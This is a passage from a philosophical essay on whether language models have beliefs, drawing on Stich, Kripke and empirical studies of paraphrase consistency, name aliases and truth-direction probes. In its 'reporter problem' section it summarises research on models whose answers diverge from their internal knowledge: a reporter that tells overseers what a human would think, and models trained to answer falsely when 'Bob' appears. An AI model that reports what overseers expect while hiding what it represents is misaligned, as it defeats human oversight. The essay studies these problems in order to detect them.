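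Premise 4 is false of a language model, which readily produces sentences saying that trees grow, need water and can burn. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever even use holism to argue that models have beliefs. On Millière and Buckner's account of the argument, we are normally justified in saying that a model has answered a question. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so we are also justified in attributing a whole network of beliefs and intentions to the model. But a person can keep giving the same answer after losing most of the related beliefs they once had.

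### Mrs T and President McKinley

Stich described such a person, Mrs T, in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. She was a young woman when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901, and the news shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, she still replied "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to him, but she could not say whether he was dead, or what an assassination or death was.

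In the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich uses the case of Mrs T to argue that the right way to describe a belief depends partly on what else the believer believes.

1. As a young woman, Mrs T believed that McKinley was assassinated.
2. In old age, she still had a state that led her to give the same answer to the same question.
3. In old age, she did not believe that McKinley was assassinated.
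4. The relevant difference between the two times is that she had lost other beliefs, including her beliefs about death.
5. Therefore, whether a state is the belief that McKinley was assassinated depends on the believer's other beliefs.

Premise 3 is an intuition, and there is some reason to doubt it. Tyler Burge pointed out that we often have beliefs involving concepts we only partly understand. Suppose a man who doesn't know that arthritis affects only joints complains of arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false, but it is still about arthritis, because his community's usage fixes what he means by the word. If Mrs T's words also kept their public meaning, perhaps she still believed that McKinley was assassinated but no longer understood what she believed. However, the man at least knows that arthritis is a painful condition, whereas Mrs T could say almost nothing about assassination.

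Premise 4 would be false if she had lost the words but kept the beliefs. We could test this by showing her a newspaper headline announcing McKinley's arrival in town. If it astonished her, she knew more than her answers suggested.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is weaker than Davidson's holism. The belief about McKinley might depend on only a few others, such as the belief that victims of assassination are dead, rather than on a large network. It would still be hard to say which few, because Mrs T lost her memory gradually and there seems to be no single fact whose loss ended her belief.

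### Similarity to the evaluator's own state

Stich's account of belief reports allows for this gradual change. In the next chapter of the book, *A Content Theory of Belief*, he begins with the idea that we describe other people's beliefs by relating them to beliefs we might have ourselves. On the first version of the account, an evaluator who says "S believes that p" means that S has a belief with the same content as the belief she would express if she now said "p" sincerely and straightforwardly. Stich needs the conditional "would express" because we can report beliefs that perhaps nobody has ever sincerely asserted, such as the belief that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles.

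More than one belief can contribute to an utterance. Someone might say that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta because she thinks you asked, or because she thinks you have just named Abidjan. In both cases, her belief about Ouagadougou plays the central role, and Stich's account uses that belief for comparison.

Requiring the same content is too strict if content depends on surrounding beliefs, which always differ a little between people. Stich therefore replaces sameness with similarity. Roughly, when an evaluator E speaks in a conversation c:

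"S believes that p" is true if and only if S has a belief state similar enough, in the respects that matter in context c, to the state E would express by "p".

Two states can be similar in what they refer to, in how they interact with other states and behaviour, or in the beliefs that surround them. As Mrs T's memory failed, her state became less and less like the one we would express by "McKinley was assassinated". The account also explains why we can judge the same case differently in different settings. A neurologist testing which names her patient can still connect with which events might say that Mrs T believes McKinley was assassinated, while a relative wondering whether Mrs T still mourns him would probably deny it. As with unspoken modes of presentation, the conversation affects whether the report is true without changing Mrs T's mental state.

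One objection is that any two states are similar in some respect, so the account predicts nothing unless we can tell which respects matter before we decide whether the report is true. We often can, because we know what the evaluator wants to find out. Another objection is that the account makes the evaluator the standard, so if two evaluators understand "safe" differently, the same sentence about the same model could be true when one says it and false when the other does. Stich accepted that content depends on resemblance to us, and concluded that content had no place in a mature science of behaviour. An engineer with a more modest aim can keep using belief reports and specify which similarities she is relying on.

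### Does the model believe that the drug is safe?

In a hypothetical case, almost every sample from a pharmacy's model contains the claim that a certain migraine drug is safe. To a doctor, "safe" means roughly that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will take it, at the recommended dose. The evaluator tests seven inferences that a doctor would draw from this claim, using fresh conversations for each. The results below are invented.

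| Inference | Model's result |
|---|---|
| The drug may still have side effects. | Passed |
| Ten times the recommended dose may be dangerous. | Passed |
| Its safety for adults does not show that it is safe for infants. | Passed |
| If one user in 50 develops liver failure, the drug is not safe. | Failed |
| If the maker lets the drug's licence lapse to save a fee, the drug is as safe as before. | Failed |
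| A drug that no regulator has reviewed may be safe if large trials found no serious harm. | Failed |
| If a regulator approved a drug because of faked trials, the drug may not be safe. | Failed |

The evaluator puts the facts about liver failure in the prompt. Otherwise, she could not distinguish a model with an unusual concept of safety from one that has our concept but doesn't know about the liver failures. She also asks whether the liver failures happened. The model says they did and still calls the drug safe, so its answer can't be due to doubts about the figures.

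The model seems to call a drug safe if and only if a regulator has approved it. This explains the failures, and it also explains the passes, because the leaflet that comes with an approved drug lists side effects, doses and age limits. The hypothesis that the model believes the drug is approved predicts all seven results, while the hypothesis that it believes the drug is safe predicts three. An interpretationist would prefer the first hypothesis.

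Neither Davidson nor Stich gives a list of inferences that a model must make to count as having a belief. On Stich's account, which inferences matter depends on the purpose of the report. A stock clerk who wants to know whether the model will include the drug in a list of permitted medicines can truly say that it believes the drug is safe, but a doctor who relies on the model to warn her about new dangers cannot. The inference about liver failure is probably the hardest to do without, since people mostly ask whether a drug is safe because they want to know whether it will hurt them. The inference about unreviewed drugs seems less important, since many people would also fail to make it and we still say that they believe their medicines are safe.

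Real models can give similarly mixed results, as the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did.

### Beliefs that no sentence reports

The pharmacy's evaluator was lucky that English has the word "approved". In Stich's 1979 paper, a dog named Fido loves bones and scorns other food, but he ignores very small and very large bones and can't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in suitably flavoured soya protein. Suppose that after years of research, psychologists discover that Fido treats an object as a bone exactly when it has properties P₁, P₂, ..., Pₙ, each a complicated matter of shape, texture or surface chemistry.

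Stich argues that when Fido sees one of these objects, we still can't say what he believes. "There is a bone in front of him" uses our concept of a bone, which doesn't cover the same objects. "There is an object with P₁ to Pₙ in front of him" is even worse, because nobody could believe that without knowing some organic chemistry.

This argument depends on how finely we divide propositions. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the chemical description does give the content of Fido's belief, even though he couldn't understand the description. That content is the set of worlds where an object with those properties is in front of him. But the report would mislead anyone who used it to judge what Fido can infer.

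Stich thought it awkward to count a state as a belief if we can't specify its content, because we would have no obvious way to say when it was true or whether the believer's inferences led from truths to truths. But he also thought it awkward to deny that such states are beliefs. A future scientist might teach a theory so unlike ours that we couldn't express it, and she would surely have beliefs about her subject. Stich concluded that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether such states are beliefs.

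In discussing thought logging, Chalmers raises the possibility that some of a system's attitudes are to propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express. The log would then need new notation, which might still capture those propositions imperfectly. We already have reason to describe some representations without sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings, for example, can be accurate or inaccurate, and we might describe its content better with a spatial structure than with a list of sentences.

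Human language might also lack concepts that a language model has. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) begins with a dialogue by the writer Scott Alexander. A child complains that an AI doesn't really understand water, because it knows only how words relate to one another. An angel then makes a similar complaint about human chemists, who lack concepts so foreign to human language that the dialogue prints them as asterisks. The paper also adapts an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, whose twigs and branches can be completely different inside. The image is a good reason not to assume that a model that produces our sentences also has our concepts, but it doesn't show that any model has a concept we can't express.

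The evidence from inside models is hard to interpret. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activations using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024, researchers used one with 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, Claude interpreted the features, and just under half seemed interpretable. Some of the others might be concepts that have no human word, by-products of the method, or ordinary concepts that nobody has recognised. The labels on the interpretable features can also be imprecise. Other bridges can activate the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", much as Fido's category of bones includes fakes.

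### The reporter problem

If a model's internal states differ a lot from our beliefs, we might train a program to translate those states into our language. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a basic difficulty with this plan in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief stole the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video would look normal, but the AI's internal state might still contain the information that the diamond is gone.

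To get at this information, the developers train a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They reward the answers that they judge correct. Two kinds of reporter would earn the same reward:

- A direct translator works out what the AI's state represents about the diamond and puts this into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would think and gives that as its answer.

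Both reporters give the same answers as long as people can tell from the video what has happened. When the thief puts up his picture, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. More training examples of the usual kind will not show developers which reporter they have. If the AI's concepts are very different from ours, the simulator might be easier to learn, because translation would be more complicated than imitating human judgements. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined many training strategies, looked for a possible case in which each would fail, and left the general problem open.

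Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) later tried a related method on real language models, searching a model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Their method doesn't use human labels, so it might avoid copying human mistakes. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it, it failed to generalise in very basic ways. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found that if the prompts included a fictional character's opinion, the method could pick out that opinion instead of the truth, which is close to what a human simulator does.

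Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) had more success with models they trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often recover the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one, including on questions harder than those used in training. Information about the truth can therefore remain readable inside a model that answers falsely. However, the experimenters already knew the correct answers, and their questions used ordinary human concepts, so they didn't test whether a reporter could translate a concept that has no human word.

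### When an approximate report is good enough

David Armstrong thought that we can report a dog's beliefs without knowing its exact concepts. On his view, when we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we are speaking transparently. We claim only that the dog has some concept that picks out the same man as our words "its master", another that picks out the same door, and a third that applies to much the same pairs of things as our word "at". Animal psychologists might later discover the exact content of the belief.

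Stich objected that English has no reading of "believes" that works this way. A transparent report lets us swap two names for the same thing, but not two predicates that happen to apply to the same things. Suppose the people who are going to audit Jones's class are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. If Jones believes that the head of department is going to audit his class, it doesn't follow on any reading that he believes she has seen a giant panda born in captivity.

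We could introduce a new verb that allows both kinds of swap. Stich replied that Armstrong's proposal would still require an exact, opaque report of the same belief, and Fido's case suggests there may be no such report. But an evaluator who only wants to predict behaviour can drop this requirement. She needs the believer to have concepts that cover roughly the same things as her words, even if no sentence expresses those concepts exactly.

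Rachel Goodman questions the requirement for ordinary reports as well. She rejects the assumption that "S believes that P" is true if and only if S has a belief with exactly the content P. Without that assumption, the report about Malcolm's dog could be true even if the dog thinks of the oak in a way we can't put into words. Chalmers makes a related suggestion about AI systems whose connection to their surroundings is uncertain. We can usually say that such a system has a belief about "the clear liquid around here", rather than about water, without losing much explanatory power.

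The accuracy of predictions based on an approximate report depends on which cases come up. The people at the window expect the dog to keep barking at the oak, and they will be right whatever the dog knows about trees. A loose description of the pharmacy's model is riskier. Suppose the model covers 100 approved drugs, of which 98 are safe and two are dangerous. An evaluator who assumes that it can tell safe drugs from dangerous ones will correctly predict its verdict on the 98 safe drugs, but she will be wrong about the other two, which it also calls safe. She can still use "safe" in her reports if she adds that the model keeps calling a drug safe after learning that it causes serious harm.

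## Do differently worded questions reveal one belief?

The pharmacy's evaluator chose questions on which "safe" and "approved" call for different answers. We can also test a model with questions that should get the same answer, such as one question worded two ways or asked using two names for the same person. If the answers differ, the model may have one belief that some wordings bring out more reliably than others, a separate belief for each wording, or no belief on the matter.

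Further questions can help us decide whether the invented model has one belief about George Eliot's birthplace, two, or none. If it has one, we should be able to predict its answers to questions using one name from its answers to questions using the other. If it has two, its answers should be consistent within each name but not between them. If it has none, even its answers to questions using the same name will be poor predictors of each other.

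### Paraphrases and implications

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues measured how often a language model gives the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues applied this measure to models with about 100 million weights, which they had trained to answer factual questions. One pair of questions asked what team Ali Kanaan plays for and what team he is associated with. The models gave matching answers to 69.5 percent of such pairs.

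A second set of paraphrases often changed the name as well. In one example, "Mary Good" became "Mary Lowe Good", and "award received" became "winner of". The models gave matching answers on this set only 25.8 percent of the time. The new names may not be the only cause, because the description of the relation changed too. Some questions also had several correct answers, so a model that named one of Mary Good's awards the first time and another the second would count as inconsistent, although both answers were true.

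On the first set, the models matched their original answer 91.8 percent of the time when that answer was correct, but only 61.4 percent of the time when it was wrong. We would expect this gap if many of the wrong answers were guesses. A model with no view about Kanaan's team still has to output something, and it may guess differently when the question is reworded, so two different answers don't show that it holds conflicting beliefs.

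Hase and colleagues also tested whether the models respected simple implications. For example, "A viper is a vertebrate" implies "A viper has a brain." When a model correctly judged the first sentence of such a pair, it correctly judged the second 85.6 percent of the time. Anyone who denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models drew this kind of conclusion in only 16.5 percent of the cases that called for it. They may have learned to recognise many true sentences individually without connecting them. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

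### One number behind sixteen answers

Much larger models now do much better, at least when the name stays the same. Smolin and Wilder's experiment on kidney disease, Werewolf and social science tested more than paraphrase, because its 16 questions about each case called for different kinds of answer. In the kidney cases, three questions asked how likely it was that a patient had the disease. The model had to answer one with a probability, another by picking one of five ranges, and the third by choosing a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

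The other 13 questions asked for decisions. One asked whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least some threshold, four offered a bet on the disease, and four stated how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. The researchers matched these 12 questions in sets of three. A threshold of one third, a bet that wins two points or loses one, and a missed case that is twice as bad as a needless test should all lead to the same decision.

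Smolin and Wilder estimated the model's degree of belief, z, from the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. With the strongest models, z accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers.

Part of this success could come from the freedom to fit each question separately, since every question has its own α and β. The researchers therefore also tested a stricter version for the matched questions:

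logit Pr(yes) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the question implies, such as one third, and all the questions share one α and one β. The researchers fitted α and β to two of the framings and predicted answers in the third. They did the same with subjects, fitting to two, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and predicting answers in the remaining one. Predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but became much less accurate for weaker ones.

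If a model had one belief that guided its bets and another that guided its stated probabilities, two numbers should predict its answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder found that adding a second number made almost no difference. For the best models, the probability stated in response to a single direct question achieved over 90 percent of the predictive success of z when inferred from all the other answers. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

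(The researchers used only cases in which a model's answers to all 16 questions were in a readable format. This excluded few cases for most models, but it left only 63 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.)

These results are impressive, but they don't quite show that one state lies behind all 16 answers. Suppose two doctors who have never met read the same 500 patient profiles. One writes down probabilities, and the other decides whom to screen. If both are competent, we could predict the second doctor's decisions quite well from the first doctor's probabilities, because both would worry about the same patients, but we would not conclude that they share a belief state. Similarly, a model could assess each patient afresh for every question and reach similar assessments because the profile is the same.

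Another check limits how different those assessments could be. If, among patients with the same z, those a model chooses to screen turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decision must draw on information that z leaves out. Khurram Yamin and colleagues (2026) had shown that this difference should not appear if z is the belief on which an agent approximately maximises its expected payoff. Smolin and Wilder found very little difference of this kind in the most capable models. However, two doctors who weighed the evidence in the same way would also pass this check.

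Whether this matters depends on the account of belief. For an interpretationist, the successful predictions are enough, so there is a good case that the strongest models have beliefs about these patients. A representationalist also wants to know whether the model uses the same internal state each time, which requires examining the model's internals.

Every prompt Smolin and Wilder print is in English, and the description of the patient, player or experiment stays the same across all 16 questions. Their results therefore don't show what would happen if half the Werewolf questions referred to a player by a nickname, or if the patient's profile were in French.

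### Uneven answers from weaker models

Suppose a model puts the probability that a patient has kidney disease at 50 percent but declines a bet that gains two points if the patient has it and loses one if not. An ideal gambler would accept the bet at any probability above one third. We might conclude that the model has no coherent belief about the patient, or that its bets and its reports express different beliefs.

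The language model's answers may still depend on one belief. In the version of the statistical model that gives each question its own α and β, the chance of a yes is one half when logit(z) equals −α/β. A ratio α/β of about 0.69 puts this point at one third, which matches the ideal gambler. A ratio of −0.41 puts it at 0.60. A language model with that second ratio accepts the bet only when it is fairly confident, so it declines at 50 percent. Once we know where this point is, we can predict the language model's bets from its reports, and vice versa.

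Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent question about a threshold or about costs. The strongest models largely lacked these shifts. The researchers suggest that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, though not in the form of probabilities to which they apply a rule. The researchers don't assume that the shifts are irrational, since many people also dislike risk.

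This explanation works only if the shift is regular. If a model declined bets on some patients and accepted them on others with the same z, no values of α and β would fit, and there would be less reason to say the model has a belief. The weaker models showed regular shifts but also a lot of noise.

Smolin and Wilder cite work by Chacha Chen and colleagues (2026), among others, in which models stated probabilities that broke the laws of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do this too, and that a noisy report can still come from a belief that predicts what the speaker will do.

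### When the reasoning differs

The experiment's best evidence that a model has more than one belief comes from the test in which it reasons about a case before estimating a probability. One of the kidney patients was a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. When reasoning about him, the model might focus on his age one time and on his lack of other risk factors another time.

Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in the estimates for a single case was associated with differences in the reasoning. The example of the two doctors can't explain this result, because the patient is the same throughout. Something that differs between the instances must affect their estimates.

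It therefore makes sense to say that two instances of one model can have different degrees of belief about the same patient. The difference may be small, since the figure is a share of the variation within a case and does not measure the size of that variation. It is also natural for such beliefs to change, because an instance that has just listed the patient's risk factors has more to go on than one that has only read his profile. However, the researchers used only two models for this test, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

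### Two names for one person

Testing names requires a different kind of experiment. Wikipedia has redirect pages that take a reader from one title to another, for example from "NYT" to "The New York Times". In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used these pages to find other names for the subjects of 14,672 facts. They then asked 13 models about each fact, both with the subject's Wikipedia title and with at least one other name. The other names include birth names and pseudonyms, so the experiment covers cases like the George Eliot example.

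The language model Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary experiment, Nishida and colleagues asked this model 14,489 pairs of questions, and in 23.7 percent of the pairs it was right under one name and wrong under the other. That figure understates the effect, because the model was wrong under both names in almost half the pairs, and these counted as consistent even if the two wrong answers differed. Their counts imply that when the model was right under the article's title, it was wrong under the other name about 40 percent of the time.

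In the main experiment, the size of the effect depended on the kind of name. The models were largely consistent across small changes of spelling, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee". They were much less consistent with aliases and abbreviations, especially initials such as "NYT". Larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was perfectly so. The 13 models tested did not include the newest leading ones, so current systems may do better.

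A single belief could explain some of these failures. The model may have the information about Guetta, with an unfamiliar name making it harder to retrieve. If that were the whole explanation, the model should do at least as well with the familiar title as with the alias, apart from some noise. But in 608 pairs of the preliminary experiment, Pythia-12B was right only under the alias. For example, it gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

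The model also does not seem to learn about each name entirely separately. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name occurred in the training text of several models, and how often the same person or thing occurred under any name. Both counts helped to predict whether a model answered correctly, whereas only the first should help if information never passed between names. For Pythia-12B and names other than article titles, the correlation between the total count and accuracy was 0.146 after the researchers controlled for the frequency of the name itself. The correlation between the name's own frequency and accuracy was 0.064 after they controlled for the total count.

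These correlations are weak, and famous people may also be easier to guess about. Still, the correlations suggest that a fact the model has learned under one name is sometimes available under another. This makes it hard to give a single answer to how many beliefs the model has, since the names may lead to the same information for some people but not for others.

A model can give different answers about Jack Back and David Guetta without making a logical mistake if it hasn't learned that they are the same person. Nishida and colleagues therefore asked Pythia-12B directly whether pairs of names belonged together. It answered yes to only a third of the true pairs and no to 71 percent of the false ones, barely better than chance overall. But recognising a pair didn't seem to determine whether the model could use that link when answering factual questions. Pythia-12B recognised initials about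 as often as long versions of a name, but its factual answers were much less consistent for initials.

The word "actor" alone isn't enough to establish that the model has two beliefs about Guetta. If the model also named films Jack Back had appeared in, and named the same ones in later conversations, it might have a false belief about someone it thinks of as an actor. If its answers about Jack Back changed each time, it would be more reasonable to say that it has a belief under one name and none under the other. Nishida and colleagues didn't ask such follow-up questions. They also recorded only one answer to each wording, so some of the changes may reflect small shifts between two almost equally probable answers.

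### Reversed questions and ambiguous names

A language model can correctly answer a question about how two people are related when the question names one of them, but fail when it names the other. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this kind of failure the reversal curse. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4, for example, could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed when asked to name Pfeiffer's son.

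It seems better to say that the model has the information that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother but can retrieve it only when asked about Cruise, not when asked about Pfeiffer. This would be a fragmented belief in the sense that Friedman and Duede discuss, available for some tasks and not for others. We could instead say that the model believes Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother and doesn't believe that Cruise is her son, but the two claims are so closely connected that it is hard to see how anyone could believe the first without the second. People have similar trouble with retrieval when they can translate a word from a foreign language but not into it.

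The reversal curse concerns what a model learns in training. If the sentence about Pfeiffer is in the prompt, a model can usually work out the reverse. To test whether the weights connect George Eliot with Mary Ann Evans, an evaluator should therefore ask in both directions, in separate conversations. The model may be able to give George Eliot's real name but not the name Mary Ann Evans wrote under.

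A name can also refer to more than one thing. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 words such as "Apple", "Jaguar" and "Disney", which can stand for a company or for something else. All six could describe both things when the prompt specified which one. When it did not, and only one reading made sense, the models used that reading about 80 percent of the time. They did best when it was also their default reading. For "Boeing", the default was the company, and none of the models took the name to mean the founder when asked for Boeing's date of birth.

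A mistake like this doesn't necessarily show a false belief about Boeing, because the model may have misunderstood the question. Sedova and colleagues then asked the models to confirm facts the models had just given, and no model confirmed all of them. GPT-3.5 answered no when asked whether Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that same date as his date of birth.

This reply seems too little evidence to attribute two beliefs about Disney's birthday to GPT-3.5. The prompt asked for a yes or no before the explanation, so the model had to answer before it wrote out the date. The question also used the odd phrase "a person Disney". The model gave the same date both times, which suggests that it had a single piece of information and that its "no" was unreliable. This is a good reason not to treat every one-word answer as assent.

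### Truth directions

All the evidence discussed so far comes from models' outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards also require evidence from inside a model. Much of that evidence concerns truth directions, which are directions in a network's activation space that separate true sentences from false ones.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, compare several ways to find one. The simplest is to average the activations for many true sentences, average those for many false ones, and subtract:

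θ = (average for true sentences) − (average for false sentences)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average for true sentences is (3, 1) and the average for false ones is (1, 1), then θ is (2, 0). Only the first number separates the two groups, so a probe based on θ ignores the second. To judge a new sentence, the probe measures how far its activations lie along θ from the midpoint between the groups and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A sentence at (3, 1) gets about 0.88, and one at (1, 1) about 0.12.

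These readings resemble credences in that they respond to evidence. Schouten and colleagues put one sentence before another and checked whether the first changed the probe's reading for the second. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more likely after a sentence saying that four children are playing in water. On school science questions, one probe for Llama 2 7B gave an average reading of 0.50 to answers with no supporting statement. The average rose to 0.78 when earlier statements supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it.

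But the readings also changed when they shouldn't have. The researchers replaced the relevant statements with unrelated ones or random characters. When they had trained the probe on questions without preceding statements, this irrelevant text often changed the reading about as much as the relevant statements did. Training the probe on examples that included relevant statements reduced the problem but did not remove it.

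The direction seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations for a supporting statement towards falsehood, the probe's reading for the conclusion fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is some evidence of use, one of the four standards, but it comes from models that are now old, and the effect was measured with a probe rather than in what the model wrote.

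In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), models gave a lower probability to the correct completion of a sentence when false sentences came before it. One possible reason is that true sentences tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. After two false claims, a model can then predict the next word better by giving more probability to a third. If so, the direction may partly track what kind of text the model is processing.

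The experimenters then shifted the activations towards truth, and the correct completion tended to become more probable again, even after false sentences. The model therefore still contained the information needed for that completion. This is consistent with a single belief that the false sentences had made harder to express.

### How a conversation can reverse the readings

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether truth directions survive longer conversations. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in, and found a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. For a set of questions, they then measured:

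margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The score is the answer's position along the direction. Factual answers tend to score higher when the margin is positive and lower when it is negative.

A very simple prompt could reverse the positions of factual and non-factual answers along the direction. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of the real answers, and two example answers followed. After that, the non-factual answers to new questions lay further towards the "factual" end. The original direction may have reflected which answer was appropriate to give, which is normally the true one.

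To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues looked for a new direction that gave correct readings both with and without the opposite-day prompt. They then replayed longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions related to the conversation reversed. The model's answers changed in a similar way, as the following percentages of correct answers show.

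| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

A simple explanation is that the prompt changed the model's belief about chakras. The change appears in the model's internal state as well as its output, and it affects a group of related answers together. Both are signs we would look for if a belief had changed.

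Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, think it more likely that the model was playing a role. They had another model write an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma processed the argument, its readings shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect, perhaps because a story doesn't give the model the role of someone who holds the views in it. It also made little difference whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation about consciousness or the researchers had replayed someone else's to it.

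The argument between the two copies is the strongest evidence for this interpretation, since people don't usually change their beliefs each time someone else speaks. The chakra conversation also contained no good evidence for its claims, and a belief should be stable unless new evidence appears. A barrister's acceptance of her client's innocence seems a closer comparison. Still, a role that persists and guides everything the model does for the rest of a conversation might deserve to count as a belief of that instance, at least for an interpretationist. (The questions about consciousness are also an awkward test, because people disagree about the right answers.)

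Role play doesn't explain why the readings for general facts stayed consistent during the same conversations. A single stable belief is the simplest explanation for those readings. So a model may have a stable belief about whether sound travels through empty space while, in the same conversation, its answers about chakras depend on the role it is playing.

Suppose a probe on the invented model reads 0.95 under "George Eliot" and 0.55 under "Mary Ann Evans". This would suggest that the name changes the model's state, but since an irrelevant sentence can also move a reading, the evaluator needs to know how much the reading changes when nothing relevant does. She could add a remark about the weather to the question, or misspell "George". If these changes also moved the reading by about 0.4, the gap between the two names' readings would be no evidence of two beliefs. If they hardly moved it,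 and other writers' birth names had no similar effect, she would have much stronger evidence that the model represents the novelist differently under each name.

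## Translating what a model says into a report of what it believes

An evaluator who wants to report the invented model's French answers in English has to infer a belief from an answer and translate a sentence. People usually do both without trouble, but Kripke showed in *A Puzzle About Belief* that these steps can lead to an absurd report about a rational speaker.

### Pierre

The speaker is Pierre, the Frenchman who admired Londres from a distance and dislikes London now that he lives there. He learned English from neighbours who knew no French, so nobody told him that the two names refer to the same city. When he speaks French, he still says "Londres est jolie."

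Disquotation works in French as it does in English. To get from French to English, Kripke relies on the translation principle that if a sentence is true in one language, its translations into other languages are also true. Salmon adds that the translation must be literal, because translators sometimes have other aims. For example, a French history book may quote Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty or give me death!" in French, although he said it in English.

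With these principles, the argument runs as follows.

1. Pierre is a normal speaker of French and, on reflection, sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie."
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the translation principle, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre is also a normal speaker of English and, on reflection, sincerely assents to "London is not pretty."
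5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
6. Therefore, Pierre has contradictory beliefs.

Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, states the principle that makes this conclusion puzzling: no logically competent person believes contradictory things. Even if Pierre were a leading logician, he couldn't find a mistake by thinking harder, because he lacks a fact about geography. Kripke also imagines that Pierre had said in French only that if New York is pretty, Londres is too. Together with his English remark that London is not pretty, this implies that New York is not pretty. But Pierre would be reasoning badly if he drew that conclusion while thinking the names might belong to two cities.

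The stronger disquotational principle leads us to contradict ourselves. Pierre doesn't assent to "London is pretty", so by that principle he does not believe that London is pretty. But we have already concluded that he does believe it.

Withdrawing either report is hard to justify. If we deny that Pierre believes London is pretty, we have to say either that he never believed it or that he has stopped. Before he moved, he was like Marie, who has never left France and also says "Londres est jolie". If his move could show that he had never had the belief, we couldn't be sure about Marie until we knew where she would end up living. He doesn't seem to have stopped believing it either, since he insists that he hasn't changed his mind about anything. If we deny that he believes London is not pretty, we treat him differently from his English neighbours, who say the same thing on the same evidence.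 If an electric shock destroyed his French and all his memories of France, we would surely say that he believed what his neighbours believe, yet losing his French and those memories can't have given him a new belief.

Pierre's position doesn't depend on his associating different descriptions with the two names. He would be in the same position if he knew Londres as the capital of Angleterre and London as the capital of England, and thought that Angleterre and England were two countries. Those descriptions are the same by any ordinary translation.

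The argument never replaces one name with another for the same thing, the step that seemed to cause the trouble with Hesperus and Phosphorus. Kripke concluded that we shouldn't be quick to blame substitution for that trouble, because disquotation and translation can produce it on their own. In some cases they even seem to prove that substitution is valid. For example, Hebrew has two names for Germany, Ashkenaz and Germaniah. If we translate a Hebrew sentence containing "Ashkenaz" into English and then translate the result back using "Germaniah", the translation principle guarantees that the final sentence is true if the original was.

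### Paderewski

The problem that arises when we translate "Londres" as "London" can also arise with words for plants and animals. If Pierre saw different rabbits in each country, he might wonder whether "lapin" and "rabbit" stand for two similar species. So if we refused to translate names, and reported only that Pierre believes Londres is pretty, we would have to leave "lapin" untranslated too.

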